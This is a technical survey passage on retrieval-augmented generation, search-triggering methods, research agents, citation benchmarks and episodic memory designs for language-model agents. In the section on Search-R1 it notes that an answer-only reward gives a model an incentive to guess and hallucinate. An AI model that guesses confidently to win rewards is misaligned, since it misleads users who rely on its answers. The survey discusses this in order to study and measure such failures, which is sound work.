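Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that RAT works while "hugely mitigating hallucination", but none of these experiments counted false claims. A program can fail its tests without containing an invented fact. The GSM-Hard problems include all the information needed to solve them, and RAT searched a library of code from programming notebooks for help. The retrieved code may have provided useful examples, or the model may simply have benefited from several more attempts at the answer. Wang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing a version that revised each step without retrieved text, but they did not.

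The annotators of the creative texts considered relevance, completeness and readability as well as accuracy, so a longer, better organised text could win with the same number of errors.

Minecraft provides the best indirect evidence. A plan works in the simulator only if its recipes and tools are right, and the model can look these up. When ChatGPT was asked how to make a golden apple, its first plan combined an apple with a bucket of water, while the plan revised with RAT correctly used gold ingots. But the revised plan still called for smelting iron without first making a furnace, and for using a crafting table that no step had made.

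Independent replications of RAT seem to be scarce. *RATT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares RAT with a new method that explores several lines of reasoning. But its HumanEval figures for RAT, 59.27% on the first attempt and 80.49% within five, are identical to the original ones, so they were probably copied. GPT-4 and human experts also scored creative texts for soundness, relevance, coherence and clarity, but they did not count false claims. Texts written with RAT scored higher than those GPT-4o wrote unaided. In a number puzzle called the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 succeeded 9.0% of the time with RAT and 7.6% without it. It had no documents to search, so the difference mostly reflects revision rather than retrieval.

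RAT depends on a model revising its own draft using retrieved text. A larger study, *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), examined this step using three search methods. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 short factual questions from memory, then revised each answer after reading five retrieved passages.

| Search method | Correct before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Correct after |
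| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding search | 47.4% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 53.7% |
| BM25 keyword search | 47.4% | 10.6% | 3.3% | 54.6% |
| BM25 with a reranker | 47.4% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 57.8% |

The percentages are shares of all questions. Revision helped on balance. A better search let it correct more wrong answers but did not noticeably reduce the number of right answers it made wrong. In one case, the model had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top retrieved passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to her.

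These figures suggest that revising every step helps only when fewer than about 80% of the steps are right. With the reranker, the model repaired about 25% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 6.5% of its right ones. At those rates, revising a ten-step draft with five wrong steps would repair about 1.3 steps and spoil 0.3. If only one step was wrong, revision would repair about 0.3 and spoil 0.6. The rates would surely differ for a stronger model or a longer text, but revising every step can still do more damage when the first draft is better. This is consistent with the medical tests in which retrieval helped Llama and hurt GPT-5.4.

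Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained another model to predict which answers revision would improve. Using its predictions raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points over always revising, but still allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. For Llama, choosing between the original draft and a fresh answer written from the passages raised accuracy by about two more points. Having a model revise its own draft is therefore not always the best way to use the evidence, at least for short answers. RAT is a reasonable way to fix plans and programs, but the claim about hallucination is unproven.

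### Other rules for when to search

RAT searches once for every step, whether or not the step needs it. Other methods use different triggers.

IRCoT, the method of Khot and colleagues, searches after every sentence of reasoning and uses that sentence as the query. For the roller-coaster question, the model might write "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides", and the search would find a passage about the company. The model keeps all the passages, up to 15, while it writes the next sentence. The process stops when the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps. A separate prompt then produces the final answer from the collected passages.

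Unlike the RAT experiments, this study checked for false statements. Khot and colleagues read GPT-3's reasoning on 40 questions from each of four test sets and counted how often it contained at least one factual error. Compared with a single search, IRCoT reduced this count by half on HotpotQA and by 40% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The sample is small and GPT-3 is obsolete, but this is direct evidence that searching between reasoning steps can prevent invented facts.

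*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLARE, a method meant to search only when the model is unsure. The model first drafts its next sentence without retrieval. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, a threshold that the developer sets, the software accepts the sentence. Otherwise, the software searches and the model writes the sentence again. The software never searches if θ is 0 and searches for every sentence if θ is 1.

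FLARE bases its search query on the sentence the model has drafted, but searching for that sentence unchanged could repeat the model's mistake. If the model drafted "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", the search might return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes the uncertain words from the query or has a model write a question about them, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

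On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-3.5 answered 51.0% of questions correctly with FLARE and 39.4% with one search. Jiang and colleagues found that searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well, but on a set of common-sense questions, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences. FLARE did not significantly improve results on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions with long answers, so gains on short answers may not carry over to reports.

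FLARE can miss mistakes that the model makes confidently. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the model is about to misdate the Forth Bridge to 1964. If it gives "1964" a probability of 0.4, the software searches and can correct the date. If it gives "1964" a probability of 0.9, and is equally sure of the other words, the false date goes into the answer unchecked.

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to signal when to search. The researchers added special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2 and trained it on 150,000 examples that contained them. Before each sentence, the model computes the probabilities of tokens for "retrieve", "do not retrieve" and "continue with the same passages". In most of the tests, the software searched when "retrieve" had more than 0.2 of the three tokens' total probability. After a search, the model writes one candidate sentence for each relevant passage.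 It also produces tokens that rate the passage's relevance, how well it supports the sentence and how useful the sentence is. The software combines these ratings with the sentence's probability to choose the best candidate.

Wikipedia supported 81.2% of the atomic claims in biographies written by the 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG, as measured by *FActScore*. Llama 2 without Self-RAG training scored 78.0% with ordinary retrieval and 44.5% without retrieval, so nearly all of the improvement came from retrieving documents, and Self-RAG added only about three points. The 13-billion-parameter Self-RAG scored slightly lower, at 80.2%. Asai and colleagues explain that the smaller version tended to write shorter answers that kept closely to the evidence, which raises scores on a measure of precision.

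Self-RAG made a much bigger difference to citations. On questions with long answers, its citation precision, a measure of how often the cited passages fully support the statements, was 66.9%, compared with 2.9% for the untrained model. A small model evidently needs training to cite properly, even when it has the right documents.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the latest of the four, lets the model learn when to search. The model reasons in writing and can produce a marker that opens a search request at any point. The software runs the request, inserts three passages and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. During training, the model earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Nobody labels the right moments to search, but the model learns to search more often as training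 goes on.

The text in each training run includes retrieved passages that the model did not write, so Jin, Zeng and colleagues excluded those tokens from the learning signal. This raised average accuracy over seven test sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. The same model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 30.4% with a single search and no special training. Training it with the same kind of reward but no search gave 27.6%, so training alone does not explain the improvement.

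IRCoT averaged 23.9% in that comparison, less than a single search. When Jiang and colleagues reimplemented its retrieval rule with GPT-3.5, it also did no better than a single search on 2WikiMultiHopQA. IRCoT's original prompts contained worked examples written for each test set. Without them, a small model may write poor intermediate sentences, which then make poor queries. The benefit of repeated retrieval evidently depends on the quality of the text used as queries.

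Search-R1's reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning or whether it fits the passages, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both get zero, which gives the model the same incentive to guess, and so to hallucinate, that Kalai and colleagues criticise in benchmarks. All seven test sets also have short answers, so the results are weak evidence of whether a long report would be accurate.

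### Research agents that write reports

Companies including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell research agents, which may search dozens of times and then write a report of many pages with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the basic design with only three actions. The agent can search the web, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts; it can fetch the full text of a page; and it can stop. The pages it has fetched form a pool of evidence, D, from which the model writes the report for the user's request q:

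report = f(q, D).

The main difficulty in this kind of work is reconciling sources that disagree and keeping a long text consistent, rather than finding a rare fact. Some systems do this by revising a draft, much as RAT does. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one, TTD-DR, that starts from a rough outline and repeatedly retrieves and revises until the report is finished.

Other systems divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which a planner sets out the tasks and several researcher agents each search and write a one-page note with its own citations. A writer then extracts or paraphrases material from these notes. This keeps dozens of web pages out of the writer's context window, but it adds steps where errors can enter. If a page says that a drug "may reduce" pain in one group of patients, a note might shorten this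 to "reduces pain", and the report might then apply it to everyone. The citation would still lead to a real page on the right subject. In the study, annotators therefore compare each sentence of a report with the plan and the notes to find which agent introduced the mistake.

An agent that searches more can still choose its evidence unevenly. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that, on a test called DeepHalluBench, agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. Repetition can be a poor guide to truth on the web, where many pages copy the same claim from one source. An agent that finds a false date on five such pages may treat them as five independent confirmations.

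Tests of how well citations support claims give very different impressions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them, each with 100 research tasks.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepResearch Bench, 2025 | Whether the page at a cited address supports the claim | 78% for OpenAI Deep Research, 94% for Claude with search |
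| DRACO, 2026 | Citation quality | 65% for the best system |
| DRACO, 2026 | Factual accuracy | 68% for the best system |

If a report has 100 cited claims, the sources fail to support 22 of them at 78% accuracy and six at 94%. The higher figure does not mean that Claude wrote the better report, because citation accuracy excludes uncited claims and does not measure how much a report covers. DRACO took its tasks from real use of Perplexity in ten fields and graded reports with detailed lists of criteria. Its 68% is therefore probably not the share of claims that were true, and the two tests do not show that accuracy fell between 2025 and 2026. Both tests do show that these products had not solved the problem, and in DRACO, citation quality and factual accuracy were the weakest parts of the reports.

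Checking citations also cannot establish that a report is true, because a cited page may be wrong and false statements may appear without a citation. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) addresses this with an agent that searches for evidence on every statement, cited or not, and labels it right, wrong or unknown. The score is the number of right statements divided by the total. The separate counts are more useful than the score, because a report with 80 right, 5 wrong and 15 unknown statements gets the same 80% as one with 80 right and 20 wrong, which is much more misleading.

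*Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that no benchmark yet checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability. A system can score well on one step and still fail at another.

### What it costs to search for every claim

Searching between steps costs more than the price of the searches, because the model has to read its draft again each time. RAT also writes the draft again. Suppose a report has 20 steps of 200 tokens each, and each search returns 5,000 tokens of text. In round 1 the model rewrites 200 tokens, in round 2 it rewrites 400, and in round 20 it rewrites all 4,000. The total is

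200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 tokens,

more than ten times the length of the report. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple it.

The costs below use the GPT-5.4 mini prices from the machine-manuals study and exclude the short queries, the instructions and the search engine's fees.

| | One search | RAT, 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved text that the model reads | 5,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
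| Draft text that the model reads | 0 | 84,000 tokens |
| Text that the model writes | 4,000 tokens | 46,000 tokens |
| Total cost | $0.02 | $0.35 |

RAT costs about 16 times as much here, though 35 cents is still little for a report that someone will rely on. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because each query depends on the previous revision and the rounds have to run one after another. If each round takes ten seconds, the user waits more than three minutes.

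Checking every atomic claim requires many more searches than RAT does. If the same report contains 150 claims and the checker makes five queries for each, as SAFE does, the checker makes 750 searches. At an assumed price of one cent per search, that is $7.50, compared with 20 cents for RAT's 20 searches. But the claims in a finished report can be checked at the same time, since checking one doesn't depend on the result for another.

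A developer could therefore let the agent search as needed while it writes, then check the finished claims in parallel. Llama often changed correct answers to wrong ones when it revised them, so a checker that marks doubtful claims and shows the evidence beside them would be safer than one that rewrites the report automatically.

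## How episodic memory records and recalls a model's past

An ordinary RAG system retrieves from documents collected before the model starts work. An agent that works for weeks also needs information that those documents don't contain, such as what a user told it on Monday or which repairs it has already tried. Episodic memory records these events as they happen and retrieves some of them later.

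### Remembered events and general knowledge

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972 for memory of personal events and their relations in time and space. He distinguished it from semantic memory, which holds organised knowledge about words, concepts and rules. Remembering a trip across the Forth Bridge last summer uses episodic memory, while knowing that the bridge carries trains uses semantic memory.

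Tulving later made the definition stricter. In *Episodic Memory* (2002), he explained that episodic memory concerns what happened, where and when, whereas most laboratory experiments had only asked people what they remembered from a list. He also came to believe that episodic memory requires consciously re-experiencing the event, and thought this ability was probably unique to humans. Engineers who use the term mean something closer to the 1972 version. The software works the same way whether or not a model experiences anything when it reads that record.

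Pink and colleagues use their five properties to compare kinds of memory. Human semantic memory lasts and supports reasoning but lacks the other three properties. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now, has all five except permanence. The table shows how they assess methods for language models.

| Method | Lasts | Open to reasoning | One exposure | Particular occasion | Circumstances |
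| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extended context window | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary RAG | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| RAG with a graph of relations | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning the weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

An episodic store, unlike a document collection, accumulates from the model's own activity, so its entries can contradict one another simply because the situation changed.

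Milosevic (2026), in *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents*, gives the example of a research assistant whose user sets a significance threshold of p < 0.05 in message 20 and tightens it to p < 0.001 in message 115. The question "What is the current significance threshold?" resembles both messages, so an embedding search may well return the old value. The model would then give a wrong answer that a real message supports. To prevent this, Milosevic keeps the last ten messages in the prompt word for word, along with a project profile that another model updates after every exchange.

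### Scoring memories by recency, importance and relevance

Most systems store memory as text outside the model. Software writes new entries, indexes them for search, copies some of them into the prompt, merges related ones and sometimes deletes old ones.

Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built an influential early episodic memory system for a simulated town in which ChatGPT controlled 25 characters. The model needed a record of the past to make the characters behave sensibly. Given only a character's background and the time of day, it would send a student called Klaus to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock.

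Each character has a memory stream, a list of short descriptions such as "The refrigerator is empty". Every entry carries the time when the software created it and the time when the software last retrieved it. When a character has to act or answer a question, the software scores all the entries:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the entry was last retrieved, so it halves about every 138 hours. For importance, the model rates each new entry from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation. The software rescales each component so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the components with equal weight and puts as many of the highest-scoring entries in the prompt as will fit.

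Suppose Isabella, who runs the café, has three entries in her memory stream, and someone asks her when her party starts. The ages, ratings and similarities in this example are invented.

| Entry | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refrigerator is empty. | 2 | 0.990 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Isabella moved the party to 6 p.m. | 24 | 0.887 | 6 | 0.75 |
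| Isabella set the party for 5 p.m. | 100 | 0.606 | 6 | 0.80 |

After rescaling, the scores are as follows.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved to 6 p.m. | 0.73 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.63 |
| Set for 5 p.m. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Refrigerator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Relevance alone would have ranked the outdated time first, and recency corrects this. But the software measures recency from the last time it retrieved an entry. If Isabella had talked about the original plan an hour ago, the entry about 5 p.m. would have the highest recency and a score of 3.00, while the correct entry would fall to 1.90. A false memory that the agent keeps using can therefore stay near the top. Measuring recency from when an entry was created would avoid this, but useful old memories would then lose recency even if the agent needed them every day.

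Park and colleagues merge memories through a process they call reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day, the model reads the latest 100 entries and writes three general questions about them. The software retrieves entries for each question, and the model draws conclusions and cites the entries that support them. The conclusions are stored in the memory stream with pointers to those entries.

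Reflection lets the agent use patterns that no single entry contains. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus originally chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he saw often but hardly knew. With reflection, he chose Maria instead, because the software had stored conclusions about their shared interest in research. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so an unfounded conclusion could spread, but the pointers let someone trace it back to the original observations.

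### Moving text in and out of the context window

In *Generative Agents*, the software selects what to recall. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) leaves much of that selection to the model. Its design copies how an operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large disk.

The context window corresponds to the fast memory and has three parts. The first contains fixed instructions, including how to use the memory. The second, the working context, holds notes that the model can edit, which are usually about the user and the model's own role. The third is a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Outside the window, one database stores every message and another stores longer texts and notes.

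Paging, the movement of text between the window and the databases, works as follows.

1. Software adds each new message to the queue and saves a copy in the message database.
2. When the prompt fills about 70% of the window, the software inserts a warning. The model can respond by copying important facts to the working context or to the database of notes.
3. When the window is full, the software removes enough old messages to free, for example, half of it. It writes a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages.
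4. If the model later needs a removed message, it writes a function call, which is a structured request that the software carries out. The results join the end of the queue, a page at a time so that they don't overflow the window.
5. The model can ask to continue immediately after a call, which lets it do several searches before it replies to the user.

If GPT-4's original 8,192-token window holds 1,000 tokens of instructions and each message takes 50 tokens, the warning would come after about 95 messages and the first removal after about 144. The removed messages stay in the database, but the model no longer sees their exact words unless it searches for them. Each new summary also builds on the previous one, so small details may be lost after a few rounds.

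This approach relies on the model to judge what to save and when to search. If a user mentions an allergy in message 20, the model has to decide to save it before the window fills or to search for it later. Milosevic objects that a model may fail to save critical information in time, and prefers automatic updates by a separate model. The separate model must also judge what to keep, but the main model doesn't have to interrupt its work.

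### Adding, updating and deleting facts

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) store selected facts and try to keep them consistent. After each exchange, a language model reads the new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses one of four operations.

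| New fact | Similar memory | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user has a cat. | None about pets | Add the fact |
| The user avoids dairy because of an allergy. | The user avoids dairy. | Update the memory |
| The user now eats meat. | The user is vegetarian. | Delete the memory |
| The user is vegetarian. | The user is vegetarian. | Do nothing |

Deleting the outdated diet prevents an embedding search from returning it, but the agent could no longer use that memory to explain why it recommended a vegetarian restaurant last year. By Tulving's distinction, what remains is closer to semantic memory about the user than to a record of episodes.

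A second version of Mem0 keeps more of the history. It stores memories as a graph, in which points represent people, places and other things, and labelled links represent the relations between them. "Alice lives in San Francisco" becomes a link from Alice to San Francisco. If Alice moves, the software marks the old link as invalid but keeps it, so the agent can still reason about where she used to live.

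Both versions rely on a language model to extract facts and settle contradictions. If the model misreads a joke as a change of diet, it may replace a correct memory with a hallucinated one. Keeping the raw messages would preserve evidence of the mistake.

Extraction can also lose wording needed later. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, found that their graph memory fell furthest behind a plain embedding search on questions about exactly what the assistant had said before. They suspect that splitting a reply into people, things and relations discards the phrasing these questions depend on. Storing the original messages alongside the extracted facts is therefore safer, and the text takes up little disk space.

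### Following links from one memory to another

An embedding search compares each memory with the question separately, so it can miss a memory that is relevant only because of another one. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HippoRAG 2, named after the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories.

To build the index, a language model extracts triples from each passage, such as ("Lost Gravity", "manufactured by", "Mack Rides"). Each subject and object becomes a point in a graph, and the relation links them. The software also links phrases with very similar embeddings, treating them as synonyms. It then adds each passage as a point and links it to the phrases it contains, so the graph keeps the full text as well as the extracted facts.

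When a question arrives, the software finds the triples whose embeddings match it best, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The phrases in the remaining triples become starting points for Personalized PageRank, which simulates a walker who follows random links from point to point and sometimes jumps back to a starting point. The software ranks passages by how much time the walker spends at each. If the model discards every triple, the software uses an ordinary embedding search instead.

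The roller-coaster question from *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", needs two passages to answer. One names Mack Rides as the manufacturer, and the other says Mack Rides is in Germany but doesn't mention the roller coaster. The matching triple makes "Lost Gravity" and "Mack Rides" the starting points. If the walker is equally likely to choose either one and jumps back half of the time, it spends 13% of its steps on the manufacturer passage and 7% on the passage about Germany. It never reaches a passage about Isaac Newton that has no link to either phrase, even if the word "gravity" gives that passage a fairly high cosine similarity to the question.

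The real system also uses every passage as a starting point, weighted by its similarity to the question, so the walker can still spend some time on distractors. HippoRAG 2 also lacks much of what makes a memory episodic. Its graph connects facts well, but it has no dedicated way to record when an event happened or whether a later one superseded it. Developers could store agent logs in it, but they would have to make sure the passages contained dates.

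### Deciding what to forget

A store that only grows becomes slower to search and accumulates distractors. *Generative Agents* lets old memories lose rank, and MemGPT keeps all messages indefinitely. Rusu and colleagues instead delete entries with a low score:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × centrality + 0.20 × age.

Frequency reflects how often the system has used an entry, and centrality reflects how many links the entry has. Recency halves with every 90 days the entry goes unused, and the age term halves with every 1,000 turns of conversation after the entry is created. Every 400 turns, the system deletes entries that score below 0.10, along with their links.

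Consider an entry with no links that the system has never retrieved, so that frequency and centrality are both zero. After 180 days and 2,000 turns, the other two terms have halved twice, and the score is

0.35 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.14.

The software keeps the entry at this point, but deletes it after 270 days and 3,000 turns, when its score is 0.07. It could delete a single mention of a penicillin allergy in this way, yet would keep a false statement that the agent often repeats, because the formula doesn't measure whether an entry is true or how much harm forgetting it would do. The importance rating in *Generative Agents* would protect the allergy entry better, if the model gave it a high rating when writing it.

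### Splitting a long text into events

Memory can also operate inside the model. *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul et al., 2024) describes EM-LLM, which works with an existing model and requires no further training. It stores the key and value vectors that the model computes for each token as it reads. During attention, the model compares the current token's query vector with the key of each earlier token, then draws information from the values of the tokens that match. EM-LLM keeps the keys and values of the first 128 tokens and the most recent tokens in the context window and moves the rest to an outside store.

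It divides the stored tokens into events, following evidence that people tend to perceive a new event when something unexpected happens. The surprise of a token is

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large if the model gave the token a low probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 37% gives a surprise of 1, and a probability of 0.7% gives a surprise of 5. A token becomes a candidate for the start of a new event if its surprise exceeds

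T = μ + γσ,

where μ is the mean surprise of recent tokens, σ is their standard deviation and γ is a number that the developer chooses.

Suppose the surprises of seven tokens are 1, 3, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 4. The table shows the test for each of the last three, with γ = 1.5 and the mean and standard deviation computed over the four tokens before each one. A real system would use a longer window.

| Surprise | Preceding four | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | New event? |
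| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 3.50 | No |
| 5 | 3, 1, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 3.80 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 5.12 | No |

The last token would have exceeded either of the earlier thresholds, but it does not start another event because the text has just become less predictable, which raised the threshold. This stops the software from cutting a difficult passage into tiny pieces. A smaller γ produces more events. In one set of experiments, Fountas and colleagues used 0.001, which makes almost any token of above-average surprise a candidate for starting a new event.

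Surprise is only a rough guide to where an event begins, so EM-LLM then adjusts the boundaries. It treats the tokens as a network, with stronger links between tokens whose keys are more similar. For each pair of neighbouring boundaries, it tries every position after the earlier one, up to the later one, and moves the later boundary to the position that gives the best grouping.

Fountas and colleagues tried two measures of a good grouping. Modularity compares the links inside each event with the links that chance would produce, so higher is better:

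modularity ∝ Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ / 2m].

The sum covers pairs of tokens in the same event, Aᵢⱼ is the similarity between tokens i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of token i's links, and m is the total weight in the network. Conductance measures how much of the weight crosses an event's boundary, so lower is better. Modularity gave the best results.

### Recalling an event and its neighbours

When the model writes a new token, EM-LLM compares the current query vector with a few influential tokens from each stored event. It puts the best-matching events in a similarity buffer, a reserved part of the context window. A contiguity buffer holds the events just before and after those matches. As new events enter this buffer, the oldest ones drop out.

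The contiguity buffer imitates human recall, in which people who remember one item from a list often remember its neighbours next. The buffer also helps when the answer does not resemble the question. If a user asks what Anna did after she opened the letter, the best match is the event in which she opens it, but the answer is probably in the next event. The two buffers share limited space, and Fountas and colleagues got the best results when the contiguity buffer was no larger than the similarity buffer.

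Each layer of EM-LLM does its own search, and the searches continue as the model writes, so the model can use different events at different stages of the computation. Ordinary RAG usually picks passages once for the whole network, and an early mistake in that search affects the whole answer.

Storing keys and values takes far more space than storing the text they represent, and Pink and colleagues warn that keeping them for an agent's entire history can quickly become impractical. Developers also need access to the model's internal computation, which providers of closed models do not normally offer. EM-LLM keeps track of the order of events but does not record dates or sources. It gives all retrieved tokens the same artificial position, so position alone does not indicate how long ago an event occurred.

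### Writing facts into a matrix

Larimar compresses its memories into a fixed-size matrix with 512 rows and 768 columns. Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) trained this memory together with a language model and an encoder that turns a short text into a vector of 768 numbers.

To write a group of texts, the software puts their vectors in the rows of a matrix Z and computes a set of weights W, which act as addresses and determine how each text draws on the rows of the memory. It then looks for the memory matrix M that makes WM as close as possible to Z. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has a direct solution:

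M = W†Z.

The symbol † marks the pseudo-inverse, which works like division for matrices that have no exact inverse. Larimar stores a new fact with this calculation alone, whereas ordinary training would adjust the weights in many small steps.

To read, the software encodes the question as a vector z, finds its address and multiplies the address by the memory:

w = zM†, and the result is wM.

A small example shows why such a memory can answer a question in new wording. If a memory with two rows and two columns contains only the fact (3, 4), then in the simplest set-up a question with the vector (4, 3) retrieves (2.88, 3.84), which points in the same direction as the stored fact. A question at right angles to the fact retrieves nothing. The software converts the result into keys and values for every layer of the language model, and these influence the model's answer.

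Larimar can also add and remove facts one at a time. The update is

Cᵢ = Cᵢ₋₁ + α Wᵢᵀ Wᵢ

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ + α Cᵢ⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ (Zᵢ − WᵢMᵢ₋₁),

where C keeps track of which addresses the software has used and how often, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and α is 1 for writing and −1 for forgetting. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new fact and what the memory would currently return for it. If the memory already returns the fact exactly, M does not change.

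In the smallest possible case, the memory is a single number and every fact has the address 1. The software writes 10, so M = 10 and C = 1. It then writes 20, which makes C = 2 and

M = 10 + ½ × (20 − 10) = 15.

To forget the 10, it sets α to −1. C returns to 1, and

M = 15 − 1 × (10 − 15) = 20.

The memory now correctly contains only the 20, but before the deletion it returned 15, which was neither stored fact. In the real matrix, different facts usually have different addresses, so they interfere much less. Still, 512 rows can reproduce at most 512 independent vectors exactly, and beyond that the least-squares solution is a compromise between them. A plain-text store does not blend two entries into one, though it may return the wrong entry.

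An optional detector checks whether a question is close to anything in the memory. If not, the language model answers without the memory, so that irrelevant edits don't affect its other knowledge.

Das and colleagues designed Larimar mainly to correct or replace facts in a model, and its memory is episodic only in a loose sense. They define an episode as a group of texts written to the memory together, in no particular order. Larimar learns from one exposure, as Pink and colleagues require of episodic memory, but it has no special means of recording when or in what circumstances it learned something.

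### Storing roles, times and links

Several designs from 2026 return to text and give each event more structure. *Structured Episodic Event Memory* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where the details of one event are scattered across many messages. Suppose a user books a hotel in Edinburgh on Monday, says on Wednesday that her sister is coming too, and mentions on Friday that their train is cancelled. A search for "my Edinburgh trip" will probably find the hotel but may miss the other two messages because they don't name the city.

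For each message, the system fills in a frame with the event's participants, action, time, place, cause and manner, plus a summary and a pointer to the original text. A language model compares the new frame with the most relevant old one and checks whether they describe the same event. If they do, it merges them into one frame that points to all the original messages. When a search finds any of those messages, the system follows the pointers to retrieve the rest.

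The pointers let the model read the user's exact words instead of relying on a summary. The weak point is the decision to merge. If the system mistakenly merges two trips to Edinburgh, it will consistently retrieve the wrong train along with the right hotel.

*RippleMem*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), addresses searches that find something relevant but stop too early. In their example, an agent choosing a restaurant for a dinner finds the dinner plan, but the guest's food restriction and the type of restaurant are in separate memories that a search for the plan may not return.

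Each memory in the system consists of a self-contained sentence, its embedding, and the people, places and times involved. The language model that writes the memories must leave a field empty if the conversation does not support a value, which should keep some invented details out of the store. The system links memories that are similar in meaning or share people, places or times. For times, the strength of the link is 1 if two periods overlap and otherwise falls exponentially with the gap between them.

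Recall then takes several rounds. The software first searches by meaning, exact words, people, places and times. A language model reads the results and judges whether they are enough to answer the question. If not, it picks the most useful memories as anchors and describes what is missing, such as "the guest's food restriction". The software searches for the missing information only among memories within a few links of the anchors, and the process repeats until the evidence is sufficient, nothing new turns up or the rounds run out. This resembles the repeated searches in IRCoT, but the links narrow where to look. Recall still depends on the model detecting that something is missing, and a model that tends to guess may stop searching too soon.

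### Keeping failed attempts out of the way

An agent's own mistakes are a different problem, because a failed attempt at a task closely resembles a successful one. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping task in which each purchase had to fit the earlier ones. A similarity-based memory returned notes from both correct and incorrect attempts, and the agent bought a berry-flavoured product that broke one of the rules. Other memory systems returned details of some purchases but left out a property of an earlier product that restricted the next choice.

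Their system, MAGE, arranges the agent's history as a tree and uses four operations.

1. Grow adds each action and its result as a new point after the previous one.
2. Compress replaces the steps of a completed subgoal with a summary in an upper layer, while the tree keeps the original steps.
3. Maintain has a language model check the summary and the steps behind it against the task.
4. Revise returns to an earlier subgoal when the check finds an error, and the agent continues from there on a new branch.

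The prompt contains the summaries along the current branch, the most recent steps, and short hints about what the agent has tried on other branches. If the agent buys the wrong camera lens and then two accessories for it, Revise can return the agent to the point before it bought the lens. This removes the lens and accessories from the current history but keeps the earlier choice of camera. Changing the memory does not undo the purchases, so in a real shop the agent would still have to return the goods.

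This is a direct way to reduce self-conditioning, because most of the text of a failed attempt leaves the context window. The hints are also useful, because an agent that forgot its failures completely might repeat them. But the method depends on the check at the end of each subgoal. If the language model approves a summary that contains a false statement, that statement stays on the current branch, and every later step starts from it.

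## Whether episodic memory reduces errors over long tasks

A model with a memory system usually makes fewer errors than a model with no record of the past. It compares less favourably with a model that reads the whole text or conversation, and the result depends on the kind of task. Memory systems can also introduce errors.

### Long documents

Fountas and colleagues tested EM-LLM on Llama-3.1-8B. EM-LLM splits a text into events and recalls some of them during attention. They compared it with ordinary retrieval of five 300-word passages and with giving the model the whole text. The table shows their average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each kind of task in LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks.

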